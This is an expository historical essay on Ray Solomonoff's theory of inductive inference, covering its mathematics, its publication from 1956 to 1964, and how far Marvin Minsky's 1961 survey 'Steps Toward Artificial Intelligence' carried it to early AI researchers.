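# Minsky's 1961 Survey and the Early Reception of Solomonoff Induction in AI

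## Solomonoff's theory and how it was published, 1956 to 1964

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that the American researcher Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) set out in 1960. Writers on its history sometimes say that artificial intelligence researchers at first learned of it mainly from Marvin Minsky's survey "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence", published in the Proceedings of the IRE in January 1961. Whether they are right depends on what the theory was, how much of it Solomonoff had written down when Minsky wrote, and who else was passing it on.

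### Predicting the next symbol

Solomonoff treated induction as the problem of extrapolating a long string of symbols by working out how likely each possible continuation is. For example, a weather record becomes such a string if we write 1 for each wet day and 0 for each dry day, and tomorrow's weather is then the next symbol. In a 1964 abstract, reproduced in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*, he said that almost all, if not all, problems of induction can be put in this form.

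Bayes' rule offers a way to answer. One lists the hypotheses about what is producing the sequence and gives each a starting probability, called its prior. One then multiplies each prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observed data, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The rule does not supply the priors. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes what it calls the Bayesian establishment view, which goes back to Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage. On this view, rationality requires coherent degrees of belief but leaves the choice of priors open, so there is no universal prior. Solomonoff, who had studied at Chicago under the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, nevertheless wanted one. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) describes his aim as a completely general theory of inductive reasoning that would overcome the shortcomings of Carnap's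 theory.

His hypotheses are computer programs. Take a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it a random program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Any particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n). The chance that the machine's output begins with the data x is therefore

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over every program p whose output begins with x,

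where |p| is the length of p in bits, and each program ends at the bit that completes x, so that no program counts twice. This sum is the algorithmic probability of x. *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (2015) starts from the coin tosses and *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) from the sum, but the quantity is the same. The probability that y comes next is M(xy)/M(x). Bayes' rule is at work here in a very simple form: a program either reproduces the data or fails to, so the rule strikes out the failures and rescales the weights of the rest.

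Suppose that exactly three programs on a toy machine reproduce x, one of 3 bits and two of 5. The short program has weight 1/8, or 4/32, and each long one has weight 1/32, so their sum, M(x), is 6/32. The short program prints 0 next, and the other two print 1. The probability of 0 is therefore 4/32 divided by 6/32, or 2/3, whereas a prediction based only on the shortest program would give 0 a probability of 1. If the next symbol turns out to be 1, the 3-bit program is eliminated and the following prediction depends only on the two 5-bit programs. Several long programs can also match the weight of a short one. Four 5-bit programs printing 1 would have made 0 and 1 equally probable.

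On a real universal machine, infinitely many programs reproduce any data x, and some of them print x and then run forever without printing anything more. Their weight counts towards M(x) but goes to neither continuation, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to less than one. In the example, one such program of 5 bits would change the probabilities from 2/3 and 1/3 to 4/7 and 2/7. Mathematicians call a function with this kind of shortfall a semimeasure. Gács and Vitányi recall that the shortfall bothered Solomonoff, who went on advocating a rescaled version in a long technical argument with the mathematicians Leonid Levin and Robert Solovay.

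### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Solomonoff had met an earlier form of this difficulty in what he called the information packing problem, which was to find the fewest bits needed to store a given body of data. In *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, his widow, Grace Solomonoff (2026), quotes his later remark that a suitable definition would always pack an arbitrary string into one bit, which was clearly no solution. For example, if a machine were built to print all of *Hamlet* on reading a single 1, the play's program on that machine would be one bit long, and *Hamlet* would count as one of the simplest texts.

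The invariance theorem limits the damage. A suitable universal machine U can imitate any other machine T once it has read a fixed translation program r: whatever p does on T, r followed by p does on U. The shortest program for x on U is therefore at most |r| bits longer than the shortest on T, and M on U is at least 2^(−|r|) times M on T. The length of r depends on the two machines and not on the data. If translation costs 10 bits, a 20-bit program on T has a counterpart of 30 bits on U, and its weight falls from 2^(−20) to 2^(−30), a factor of 1,024. The loss is never greater than that, whether x has a hundred symbols or a billion. (The length of the shortest program now bears the name Kolmogorov complexity, although, as Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023), in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, point out, Solomonoff measured information this way several years before Kolmogorov.)

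The theorem is of little help with short data. Ten extra bits would outweigh everything in the example above. A prediction is also a ratio, and if translation adds 10 bits in each direction, the theorem alone allows the numerator and denominator to shift by a factor of 1,024 in opposite directions, which could change a very small probability about a millionfold. More data brings the predictions of different machines together. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even for terrible choices of universal machine.

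### Incomputability

Nobody can calculate M(x) exactly, because that would require knowing whether each program still running will ever finish printing x, and no general procedure can determine this. One can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p completes x. The total never falls and converges to M(x), but one never knows how far it still has to rise. The ratio M(xy)/M(x) is harder to approximate because its numerator and denominator rise at different rates, so the estimate can move up or down.

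A better formula would not remove the difficulty, because no computable method can eventually learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg shows this with an argument adapted from one that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made against Carnap in 1963. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by choosing at each step a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never learns it.

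### From worked sums to grammars, 1956 to 1959

The first paper in the series, *An Inductive Inference Machine* (1956), had none of this machinery. Solomonoff wrote it partly at the Dartmouth College summer workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, and he circulated the manuscript there, dated 14 August. It describes a machine that learns arithmetic from correctly worked examples. Each example is a 7-by-10 grid of symbols, and a problem is a grid with some symbols missing. The machine looks for small configurations, which Solomonoff called n-grams, such as an equals sign followed by a 1 with another 1 beneath it. It tests how well each n-gram predicts a missing symbol, keeps the useful ones and combines them into new candidates. The Institute of Radio Engineers printed a short version of the paper in its 1957 Convention Record.

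In an earlier version of her memoir, *Ray Solomonoff and the New Probability*, Grace Solomonoff wrote that this paper was not probabilistic, but in the 2026 version she credits it with using statistical probability to predict what comes next. The earlier description fits the machine specified in the manuscript, which works only on problems with exactly one correct answer. The manuscript mentions giving probability distributions as answers only as a plan for later work.

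A conversation at Dartmouth came closer to the eventual theory. Gács and Vitányi report that John McCarthy, one of the organisers, suggested that every mathematical problem amounts to finding an input from which a given machine computes a desired output. Solomonoff offered the problem of continuing a sequence as a counterexample. McCarthy replied that if a machine produced the opening segment and then kept going, the rest of its output would be a reasonable extrapolation. They took the idea no further, and it lacked a way to choose among the many machines that fit the same opening.

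Solomonoff next turned to grammars, influenced by Noam Chomsky's work on formal languages. "The Mechanization of Linguistic Learning" appeared in the proceedings of a cybernetics congress in 1958, and he presented "A Progress Report on Machines to Learn to Translate Languages and Retrieve Information" at a conference in September 1959. The 1959 paper treats a language as a set of symbol sequences and a grammar as a set of rules for generating them. In its second appendix, according to the summary in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*, he uses the a priori likelihood of a language to measure its complexity, gives a formula for the probability that a particular random language generated a given sequence, and applies Bayes' rule to choose between languages. By 1959, Solomonoff had combined simplicity with Bayesian inference, but he used grammars where he would later use programs.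 Minsky called the grammar schemes grammatical induction.

### The two versions of the Preliminary Report

"A Preliminary Report on a General Theory of Inductive Inference" made programs the basis of Solomonoff's theory. His employer, the Zator Company, a small research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, issued it as report V-131 on 4 February 1960 and issued a revision as ZTB-138 in November. History of Information's *Solomonoff Begins Algorithmic Information Theory* also lists a 1960 talk at a Caltech conference as a first presentation of the results. Some accounts give only the November date. Gács and Vitányi, for example, treat the November text as the first written report.

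The difference between the two versions matters because the January 1961 survey appeared about eleven months after the original but only about two months after the revision. Grace Solomonoff quotes two passages from the report. In one, Solomonoff assigns the probability 2^(−N) to a sequence whose shortest binary description has N digits. In the other, he notes that this rule uses only the shortest description, and that if a sequence can be described in several ways, each should have some weight. She cites both versions for each passage, so the central idea and the step from one description to several date from the February original.

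For machine independence, she cites the November revision and the second of the 1964 papers, but not the February text. Gács and Vitányi's discussion also points to November, though less strongly. They call machine dependence the objection that Solomonoff handled most successfully in the report, and they are referring to the November version. A missing citation is weak evidence that the February text lacks the argument entirely, but November 1960 is the earliest date these accounts support for it.

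Gács and Vitányi say that Solomonoff proved in his first papers that the length of minimal codes is machine independent. In his own abstract, Solomonoff calls it only "somewhat plausible" that the extrapolation probabilities are largely independent of the machine, provided the sequence contains enough information. (The selected bibliography *Ray Solomonoff*, on a Royal Holloway website, lists an abstract with the November revision, which ties these words to the later text.) The two statements are compatible because the first is about code lengths and the second is about predictions. A translation program is enough to bound the code lengths, but predictions are quotients of sums, and for these the bound on lengths leaves the wide gap described above unless the data are long.

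Gács and Vitányi describe faults in the formula. There are 2^n binary strings of length n, so if each has weight 2^(−n), the weights for each length add up to 1 and the sum over all lengths is infinite. Solomonoff made the sum finite by multiplying the weight of a string of length k by (1−ε)^k, for some small positive ε. The sum is then 1/ε, counting from length zero, but the theory does not determine ε, and the factor penalises long strings a second time. The modern definition does not need this factor. Its programs stop as soon as they complete the data, so no program is the beginning of another. Their weights are therefore the probabilities of mutually exclusive sequences of coin tosses, which cannot add up to more than 1.

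Using only the shortest description caused another problem. Every probability is then a power of two, and so is the ratio of any two, so a conditional probability could be 1/2 or 1/4 but never the 2/3 of the worked example. Summing over all descriptions removes this restriction. Solomonoff proposed such a sum in his 1960 report, but he had not yet found the simple ratio M(xy)/M(x). Gács and Vitányi describe him as groping towards the right formula throughout the report.

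### The 1961 reports and the 1964 papers

Three more technical reports followed in 1961. A progress report on the research from April 1959 to November 1960 appeared in January, and "A Coding Method for Inductive Inference" and "An Inductive Inference Code Employing Definitions" appeared in April. Judging by their titles, the April reports dealt with how to write descriptions compactly, which is useful for estimating a shortest program by hand. They appeared too late for Minsky's survey.

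The theory first appeared in a journal in 1964, when *Information and Control* published Solomonoff's "A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference" in two parts, in March and June. Part I presents four models of induction, whereas the 1960 abstract had one main method and some alternatives that seemed to follow from it. One is the Bayesian scheme with priors based on program lengths. Solomonoff had strong heuristic arguments that the last three models were equivalent, but was unsure whether the first was equivalent to them. He also warned that the paper contained few rigorous results, and he still treated independence from the choice of machine informally.

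One model in the 1964 papers averages over all computable ways of assigning probabilities instead of using a single universal machine. Gács and Vitányi find the proposal tentative and overly complex, though Levin later vindicated the idea. Sterkenburg notes that Solomonoff remarked near the end of Part I that this mixture is not computable. Solomonoff also introduced a forerunner of the one-way machines behind the modern definition, and it handled the infinite sum better than the ε factor had. For conditional probabilities he kept a clumsier method from 1960, adding up the probabilities of all continuations of a given length and then letting that length grow.

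In Part II, Solomonoff applied the models to three problems. For independent tosses of a possibly biased coin, he recovered Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the probability of another head after s heads in n tosses as (s+1)/(n+2). After seven heads in ten tosses, for example, the probability is 8/12, or 2/3. He then used rougher approximations to extrapolate a certain kind of Markov chain, a sequence in which the probability of each symbol depends on what came just before. The last problem was the one from 1959, finding the best phrase structure grammar for a set of strings, and he called his formal solution admittedly inadequate.

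Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, gave the precise definition in 1970 and 1971. In *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, Sterkenburg (2015) judges Solomonoff's earlier version very similar to Levin's but somewhat less exact.

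## What Minsky wrote about Solomonoff

Marvin Minsky, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, wrote about Solomonoff's theory ten years before Levin's definition. He knew the February 1960 version of the Preliminary Report and gave it one paragraph near the end of a long survey. He wrote most warmly about Solomonoff's earlier work on grammars, just before that paragraph.

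### The place of induction in the survey

The guest editor of the journal's January 1961 issue had asked Minsky to summarize the scattered work on artificial intelligence. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky divided the subject into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. The survey runs from page 8 to page 30, and its last two pages contain a bibliography of 95 numbered items.

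The first four parts of the survey are about avoiding blind search. A machine that can check a proposed solution could in principle solve a problem by trying every possibility, but Minsky put the number of move choices in chess at about 10^120. Pattern recognition helps by matching methods to the problems they suit, and learning helps by using past experience to guide the search. Planning can help even more. If every step offers ten choices, a 20-step search may take 10^20 trials. Four intermediate goals would split it into five searches of four steps each, for a total of 5 × 10^4 trials.

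The fifth part, "Induction and Models", runs from page 27 to page 28. It opens with remarks on the word "intelligence" and closes by discussing how a machine might represent itself. The three paragraphs in between are about inductive inference, and Solomonoff is the only researcher whose approach Minsky explains there. Minsky probably also cited Solomonoff in an earlier part, because he numbered his references roughly in order of first use and three of Solomonoff's papers are numbers 16 to 18.

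### Grammatical induction

Minsky imagines a machine that spends time in a complex environment and then has to describe it. Someone might ask it what will happen next, what a certain action would lead to, or what laws govern some class of events. He says that no system of inductive inference can work well in every possible universe. He regards the problem as technical rather than philosophical once we specify a universe, or a collection of them, and a criterion of success.

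Solomonoff's theory can meet this condition, so the condition does not rule out every universal method. Gács and Vitányi likewise say that no method can predict every sequence. They describe a theorem, published by Solomonoff in 1978, that guarantees good predictions for data from any computable probability distribution. These distributions cover a very large collection of universes, though not all of them. Minsky could not have known the theorem in 1960, and he did not suggest that a sum over programs might supply the collection he was asking for.

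From what he calls quite a literature on induction, Minsky picks one approach, which "currently seems to us the most promising". This is grammatical induction, and for it he cites three of Solomonoff's papers:

- "An Inductive Inference Machine", from the 1957 Convention Record of the Institute of Radio Engineers (IRE)
- "The Mechanization of Linguistic Learning", presented at Namur in Belgium in September 1958
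- "A New Method for Discovering the Grammars of Phrase Structure Languages", from a 1959 conference in Paris.

He adds that the schemes are based partly on work by Noam Chomsky and the psychologist George Miller. He does not cite the Preliminary Report at this point.

In Minsky's version, a grammar consists of some primitive expressions and rules for forming further expressions from them. Suppose the machine's experience consists of statements that a critic has labelled "good" or "bad". The machine looks for a fairly simple grammar that generates the good statements and none of the bad ones, then uses it to produce more statements, which should also tend to be good.

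For example, let the good strings be ab, aabb and aaabbb, and the bad ones ba, aab and abab. One suitable grammar has a single primitive expression, ab, and a single rule, which puts an a before any expression already formed and a b after it. This grammar yields all the good strings and none of the bad ones. It also yields aaaabbbb, which is not among the examples, and so predicts that this string is good. A list of the three good strings would also separate the examples, but it would predict nothing about new strings. The rule "any number of a's, then any number of b's" is also simple, but it allows aab, which is a bad string.

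Minsky defends the method by arguing that a simple way of separating the two sets is likely to stay useful beyond the cases that suggested it. He calls this a heuristic argument, meaning a plausible guide and not a proof. If new data contradict the grammar, a small change may repair it. For instance, if acb turned out to be good, the machine in the example could keep its rule and add c as a second primitive expression. The new grammar would generate acb, along with other new strings such as c and aacbb, which it would predict are also good.

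In the passage, Minsky does not say how to measure the simplicity of a grammar, and he refers only to ordinary problem-solving methods for finding one. His version also sorts strings into good and bad without assigning them probabilities. Solomonoff had gone further in his progress report of September 1959, where he used Bayes' rule to choose between languages, but that report is not in Minsky's bibliography.

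The name "grammatical induction" fits the 1957 paper only loosely, since the machine Solomonoff had described at Dartmouth learned arithmetic from small patterns of symbols. The paper did have some connection with grammars, though. Gács and Vitányi say it drew partly on a paper that Chomsky presented at MIT in September 1956. Writing half a century later, they also report that Minsky still thought the 1957 paper's pattern-recognition algorithms had more practical potential than people had noticed. He seems to have valued this early work for its own sake, not just as a step towards the later theory.

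### The paragraph on the Preliminary Report

Minsky says that finding an efficient grammar is much the same problem as finding an efficient encoding or program, because both require spotting regularities in the data and using them to abbreviate it. In the example above, listing the three good strings takes 12 symbols, and adding aaaabbbb would take eight more. With the grammar, one can add that string by recording only that the rule applies three times.

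Minsky then discusses the Preliminary Report in five sentences, about 120 words. He explains that Solomonoff considers all the programs that make a given general-purpose computer produce the data. Most of these programs will add something to the data if they keep running. If we weight the programs properly, "perhaps by length", we get weights for the possible continuations and so a basis for prediction.

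This is a fair sketch of the central idea. Minsky describes a sum over all the programs rather than a prediction from the shortest one alone, so he had picked up the more developed of the report's two proposals. "Most" is also accurate, because some programs print the data and then nothing more.

However, a reader could not have calculated a prediction from Minsky's description, because it fits more than one way of weighting programs. On the toy machine described earlier, a 3-bit program prints 0 next and two 5-bit programs print 1. Solomonoff's weights, which halve with each extra bit, give 0 a probability of 2/3. Weights of one divided by the program's length would also fit the description. They would be 1/3, 1/5 and 1/5, which would give 0 a probability of 5/11 and make 1 more likely. On a real universal machine, where infinitely many programs produce the data, the weights in this second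 scheme would add up to infinity.

The word "perhaps" also allows weights that do not depend on length. In a footnote to the part on search, Minsky had praised John McCarthy's proposal for listing all computable functions, which would give early places to combinations of functions already on the list. A weighting based on such a list would favour programs built from familiar parts, whatever their length.

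Minsky mentions neither Bayes' rule nor the idea of a prior in the paragraph. He was familiar with Bayesian methods, since he describes what he calls a "Bayes net" in the part on pattern recognition. But he did not present Solomonoff's weights as an answer to the old question of where prior probabilities come from, so a statistician could have read the paragraph without noticing the connection.

Minsky also doesn't mention here that nobody can compute the weights exactly, or how long even a rough calculation would take. The planning example gives some idea of the difficulty. He had called a search of 10^20 trials out of the question, and there are more than 10^20 programs of 67 bits, the length of about eight typed characters.

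Minsky spells out only one problem, the choice of computer. He says the predictions will be of interest only if someone shows that they are to some extent independent of the machine, and that it is "not yet clear" what form such a result will take.

Minsky then turns from Solomonoff to machines that represent themselves. He argues that a creature that can say how an experiment would turn out without performing it must contain a model of its environment, and that inductive inference can be seen as the problem of building that model. If the creature's actions affect the environment, the model has to include the creature. Minsky discusses prediction and action together here, but he does not suggest using Solomonoff's weights to choose actions.

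### Which version Minsky had read

The IRE received Minsky's manuscript on 24 October 1960. He cites the February version of the Preliminary Report, so the survey describes the theory as it stood before the November revision and more than three years before the 1964 papers. Minsky was keeping up with new publications, since his bibliography includes a letter that *Science* printed on 16 September, less than six weeks before the IRE received the manuscript.

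Minsky's remark about the choice of computer also suggests what was in the February report. Grace Solomonoff's memoir cites only later versions of the theory for machine independence, which alone is weak evidence that the report lacked it. But if the report had contained a clear argument that the machine hardly matters, Minsky would probably not have written that the form of such a result was still unclear. He could also have learned of such an argument outside the report, since Zator employed him at various times as a visitor, according to Gács and Vitányi, and he says in the survey that he had discussed its subjects with almost every author he cites.

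The February text may still have had an informal argument that Minsky found too vague to count. Solomonoff's claim was modest even in the abstract listed with the November revision.

### "Despite some obvious defects"

In the 1961 printing of *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky writes that, "despite some obvious defects", Solomonoff's work may point the way to systematic mathematical methods for the discovery problem. A retyped copy that circulates online omits the four quoted words, so some readers will never have seen this reservation.

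The copy also differs from the 1961 text elsewhere. Its opening summary is shorter and omits the sentence saying that machines will need some scheme for induction to handle broad classes of problems. Somebody edited the text on purpose, since first names appear where the original had only surnames. Other differences appear to be slips. For example, a note on Claude Shannon's work gives the number of contacts in an average switching circuit as about 2^n, where the original has 2^n/n. The missing reservation could be an edit or a slip, but an edit is more likely because the sentence reads smoothly without it. The copy also has a note on a bibliography that Minsky published separately. The note mentions the bibliography's reprint in *Computers and Thought*, an anthology that Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman edited in 1963, so at least some of the editing dates from that year or later.

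Minsky did not say which defects he meant. He may have meant the dependence on the machine, and anyone who had read the part on search would have seen how much computation it would take to run every program. He may also have meant the infinite sum that Solomonoff had patched with an arbitrary factor.

The four words make less difference than they might seem to. Even in the retyped copy, Minsky writes only of the "possible importance" of the Preliminary Report and says that it "may" point the way. In both texts "most promising" describes the grammar schemes, and Minsky does not call prediction by algorithmic probability the most promising approach to induction. One can argue that the praise extends to the Preliminary Report, because he treats the search for grammars and the search for programs as nearly the same problem.

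### The bibliography and the symposium paper

In the survey, Minsky promised a fuller bibliography, which appeared in March 1961 in the *IRE Transactions on Human Factors in Electronics* as "A Selected Descriptor-Indexed Bibliography to the Literature on Artificial Intelligence". Its index of subject terms let readers look up papers by topic. In *Selected Publications of Marvin Minsky*, Minsky describes it as a companion to the survey and says that it may have been the first bibliography of its kind. It filled 17 pages of the journal and 72 of *Computers and Thought*, which also reprinted the survey. A bibliography like this could help a reader find a Zator report, but it could not replace an explanation of the theory.

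Minsky's next mention of Solomonoff dealt more directly with the theory. Gács and Vitányi write that Minsky's symposium report of April 1961 prominently mentioned Solomonoff's findings, in particular the invariance theorem. They list the report as "Problems of Formulation for Artificial Intelligence", an eleven-page paper in the proceedings of the Fourteenth Symposium in Applied Mathematics. Richard Bellman edited the volume, and the American Mathematical Society published it in 1962.

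If they are right, Minsky's account changed within six months. In October 1960 he did not know what a result about machine independence would look like, and by April 1961 he gave one a prominent place. The obvious explanation is Solomonoff's revision, which came out in November 1960.

The theorem gave Minsky only part of what he had asked for. In the survey he wanted the predictions not to depend on which computer was used, but the theorem is about the lengths of programs.

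The evidence for the change is also second-hand. Gács and Vitányi quote nothing from the symposium paper, and "invariance theorem" is the modern name for a result that Solomonoff was still treating informally in 1964. Minsky may have presented something closer to an argument than a theorem. Even so, it is telling that these two specialists in algorithmic information theory cite the symposium paper as the early notice of Solomonoff's work and do not mention the January survey.

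Minsky left the symposium paper out of his selected publications. The list does include "Size and Structure of Universal Turing Machines", which is easy to confuse with it because it also came from an American Mathematical Society symposium and was printed in 1962. In it he described a universal machine with only four symbols and seven states, having reported one with six symbols and six states the year before. This work bears on the choice of machine, since a machine that small has no room for a built-in copy of *Hamlet*. It would still favour some sequences over others, and the invariance theorem does not determine which small machine to prefer.

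## Whether the survey was the main channel to AI researchers

### Who makes the claim

Gács and Vitányi come closest to saying that Minsky spread the theory, but they cite his symposium paper and not his survey. In his obituary of Solomonoff, *Ray Solomonoff, Founding Father of Algorithmic Information Theory*, Vitányi says only that Minsky "referred to Solomonoff's work already in the early 1960s". Vitányi is concerned with priority there, since he goes on to say that he knows of no earlier documents outlining an algorithmic theory of descriptions. A mention by a well-known author in 1961 is good evidence that Solomonoff had the idea before Kolmogorov published it in 1965, but it is not evidence of how many people noticed.

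Neither text says that AI researchers learned of the theory mainly through Minsky, and neither does Grace Solomonoff, although Minsky has a large part in her memoirs. History of Information credits the Caltech talk and the February report, and leaves Minsky out. These accounts are also not all independent. Gács and Vitányi repeat whole sentences of the obituary, and in *A General System for Machine Learning*, a later introduction to the 1964 paper, Vitányi refers readers to their article for Solomonoff's life.

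The strong version of the claim therefore goes beyond all of these accounts. It could still be right, but it looks like an inference from the facts that Minsky mentioned the theory and that a great many people read the survey.

### The case for the survey

Mitchell, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, calls the survey a status report for the field, four years after Dartmouth. It appeared in a leading engineering journal, and from 1963 students could also find it in *Computers and Thought*. Readers who finished it came across Solomonoff's name and the idea of weighting programs.

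Solomonoff's own reports were much harder to get than Minsky's survey. Gács and Vitányi describe Zator as a few rooms on Mount Auburn Street, where Solomonoff worked with its founder Calvin Mooers, Mooers's wife, a secretary and occasional visitors. Solomonoff had no university post, so he had no doctoral students to take his ideas to other laboratories. He lectured at nearby universities, but Grace Solomonoff recalls that students often had no idea what he was talking about, and that some fell asleep or left by the side door. Minsky's survey left some things out, but it explained the central idea in five readable sentences.

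The dates also support this case. For more than three years after January 1961, no journal carried a full account of the theory. In 1962 Solomonoff published a paper on training sequences in *Self-Organizing Systems* and a comment on a paper by S. Watanabe in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, but judging by their titles, neither was meant to explain the theory. Minsky's symposium paper also came out that year, but any readers it won for the theory would show Minsky's influence rather than the survey's.

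### People who already knew Solomonoff

The leaders of the field knew of Solomonoff before the survey. Minsky met him at a conference in 1952, and they became close friends for life. When the Dartmouth organisers were choosing participants, Minsky recommended him as a "best buy", partly because Solomonoff filled notebook after notebook with his own and other people's ideas.

Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* reconstructs the summer from those notes and those of another participant, Trenchard More. Ray Solomonoff spoke about his inductive inference machine on 10 July. His audience included Minsky, McCarthy, Claude Shannon and the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch. Shannon suggested simulating the machine by hand, and McCarthy worried about how long some of the searches would take. Minsky was happy to add any number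 of ad hoc mechanisms if they were useful, but Solomonoff strongly disagreed. He gave a second talk on 17 August, the last day.

Solomonoff listed 20 people, himself included, who attended the workshop at some point, but only three to about eight came to each daily session. The paper reached a wider audience than the talks. Herbert Simon, who attended briefly with Allen Newell, later remembered it as "a very imaginative proposal" for a system that would learn from worked examples, although Grace Solomonoff says it did not influence him. In November McCarthy sent a copy to the Rockefeller Foundation, which had helped pay for the workshop.

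Copies also circulated at a symposium on information theory at MIT that September. Vitányi says that Solomonoff presented the paper there, but Grace Solomonoff says that he only circulated it and that it never appeared in the proceedings, after McCarthy missed a deadline. Gács and Vitányi later said that he presented it at the 1957 IRE convention instead, which fits her account better.

Mooers read one copy at MIT, liked it and offered Solomonoff a job at Zator, with government money for what he called "purely speculative thinking". Solomonoff worked out the 1960 theory in that job. Mooers was interested in information retrieval, not AI, but this is the clearest case before 1961 of a reader acting on Solomonoff's work, and the survey played no part in it.

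### Routes for the 1960 theory

Nobody at Dartmouth could have learned the later theory there, because Solomonoff did not yet have it. Apart from conversation, they could have learned of it in two ways before the survey came out. One was Solomonoff's talk at a Caltech conference on cerebral systems and computers, held from 8 to 11 February 1960. The conference began four days after the date on the original Preliminary Report.

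The other channel was the post. According to Gács and Vitányi, the report went to every Air Force contractor who was "even vaguely interested in this subject". The Air Force had paid for the research, and military agencies were funding a good deal of work on computers and robotics, so the mailing could have brought the full text, and not just a paragraph about it, to many of the important researchers.

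It is hard to tell how much the mailing should count as evidence. No source gives the number of copies or names a recipient, and Vitányi's obituary contains the same sentence, so the two accounts amount to one source. The date is also uncertain. The obituary cites the November revision as the report that was mailed. If that is right, some contractors may have seen the survey in the journal before they saw the report. But Vitányi may not have been considering the February version, and a mailing in February would have reached contractors well before the survey did.

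### The case that few people noticed

Perhaps neither the survey nor the mailing made much difference. Gács and Vitányi write that Solomonoff's publications "apparently received little attention" until Kolmogorov began referring to them in 1968. Those publications include the 1964 papers as well as the reports, so on this view even a full account in a journal attracted few readers. Solomonoff seems to have felt the lack of interest. By 1968 he had proved that his method predicts well, but he did not publish the proof until 1978.

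The usual explanation is that AI researchers preferred logic. Solomonoff's Dartmouth notes record McCarthy's view that probabilistic methods would take up too much space. Solomonoff thought leaving probabilities out was the greater danger, because a machine without them could "be seriously disturbed forever by one ill-conceived example". The programs that made AI well known in the following years mostly reasoned by rules. As late as 1984, everyone on a panel at the main American AI conference except Judea Pearl agreed that probability was a misguided or inadequate way to represent uncertainty, according to the organisers of a protest workshop the next year, whose description Grace Solomonoff recounts. Ray Solomonoff gave a paper at the workshop, which he called the guerrilla workshop.

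A panel in 1984 is weak evidence about readers in 1961, though, and the word "apparently" is a hedge. Gács and Vitányi offer no count of citations. They also describe themselves as closer to mathematics than to the experimental culture of AI, and they leave it to AI researchers to assess Solomonoff's later work on learning, so they might have missed interest among those researchers. In the 1980s, Li and Vitányi remarked in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* that people working on these ideas in different subjects and countries seemed unaware of one another.

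Solomonoff himself was not obscure either. In December 1966 the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, the successor to the journal that had carried Minsky's survey, printed a survey by Solomonoff, "Some Recent Work in Artificial Intelligence". The editors evidently thought him competent to review the field for the same kind of audience. But nobody seems to have wanted to build on his theory, and a mention in a survey could not change that.

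### Which work, and which readers

Much of the disagreement comes from using "Solomonoff's theory" for two bodies of work. The schemes of 1956 to 1959 were already known by January 1961, so the survey recommended them strongly but rather late. Minsky praised the theory based on programs less, but his survey was by far the most accessible account of it in print, so the survey mattered most as a source for that theory.

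The answer also depends on the reader. Minsky's friends and the people at Dartmouth could ask Solomonoff directly, and he was often at MIT's AI laboratory in later years. Air Force contractors had the report, or would soon have it. For students, engineers without military contracts and most researchers abroad, the survey may well have been the first source on the theory and, until 1964, nearly the only one. There must have been far more of these readers than there were people at Dartmouth, but the obituaries and memoirs contain no example of one who took up the theory after reading Minsky.

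Readers could also easily turn to the survey for its other topics. The bibliography of Mitchell's introduction lists works by Newell and Simon, Frank Rosenblatt, Arthur Samuel and Oliver Selfridge, all active in AI by 1960, but nothing by Solomonoff. The omission is reasonable because her theme is the contest between symbolic and brain-inspired approaches, but it suggests that little of the survey's fame rests on two paragraphs near the end. Minsky later summed up the survey as a map of future research with an emphasis on symbolic descriptions, and did not mention induction.

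### Looking for traces in the 1960s

If the survey did send people to Solomonoff, they were most likely researchers working on learning grammars, the approach Minsky had called most promising. The decade's best-known paper on this subject is E. Mark Gold's "Language Identification in the Limit" (1967). Jerome Feldman also worked on the problem at Stanford. James Horning's 1969 Stanford thesis was about choosing between probabilistic grammars by Bayes' rule, much as Solomonoff had proposed ten years earlier.

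However, similar ideas don't show that a writer learned of the theory from Minsky's survey, and by this time a citation of Solomonoff wouldn't show it either. Gold's paper appeared in *Information and Control*, which had printed Solomonoff's two papers three years before. Horning was at the university where McCarthy, who had heard Solomonoff speak at Dartmouth, ran the AI laboratory. Both could have learned of Solomonoff's work without the survey. Better evidence would be a paper that cites the survey for the theory, or a paper on the theory written before 1964 by someone with no connection to Zator or the Air Force. The published accounts of Solomonoff's life mention no such paper.

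There is one possible candidate from before 1964, P. J. van Heerden, who wrote "A General Theory of Prediction" at the Polaroid Corporation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1963. Solomonoff lists the report in the references to his 1995 memoir, *The discovery of algorithmic probability*. The subject, date and city all fit, but the reference proves only that Solomonoff came to know of the report, not that van Heerden knew of Solomonoff's theory in 1963. Even if he did, he might have heard of it through Zator, which was in the same city, rather than from the survey.

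The people Gács and Vitányi connect with the theory did not come to it through the survey. Levin heard of it from Kolmogorov, and the statistician Jorma Rissanen said he had started from Solomonoff's own work. Neither was an AI researcher. A reader may still have gone from the survey to the Preliminary Report and then used the theory, but such a reader is so far hypothetical.

### What Minsky took from Solomonoff

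Minsky is the AI researcher with the best-documented debt to Solomonoff. In notes for Solomonoff's memorial in March 2010, Minsky wrote that in the early 1950s he had developed many theories of how neural networks might learn, but none seemed likely to lead to high-level ideas. Solomonoff's symbolic scheme for inductive inference then "completely replaced my older approach". If this is accurate, Solomonoff personally changed the direction of one of the field's founders years before the survey.

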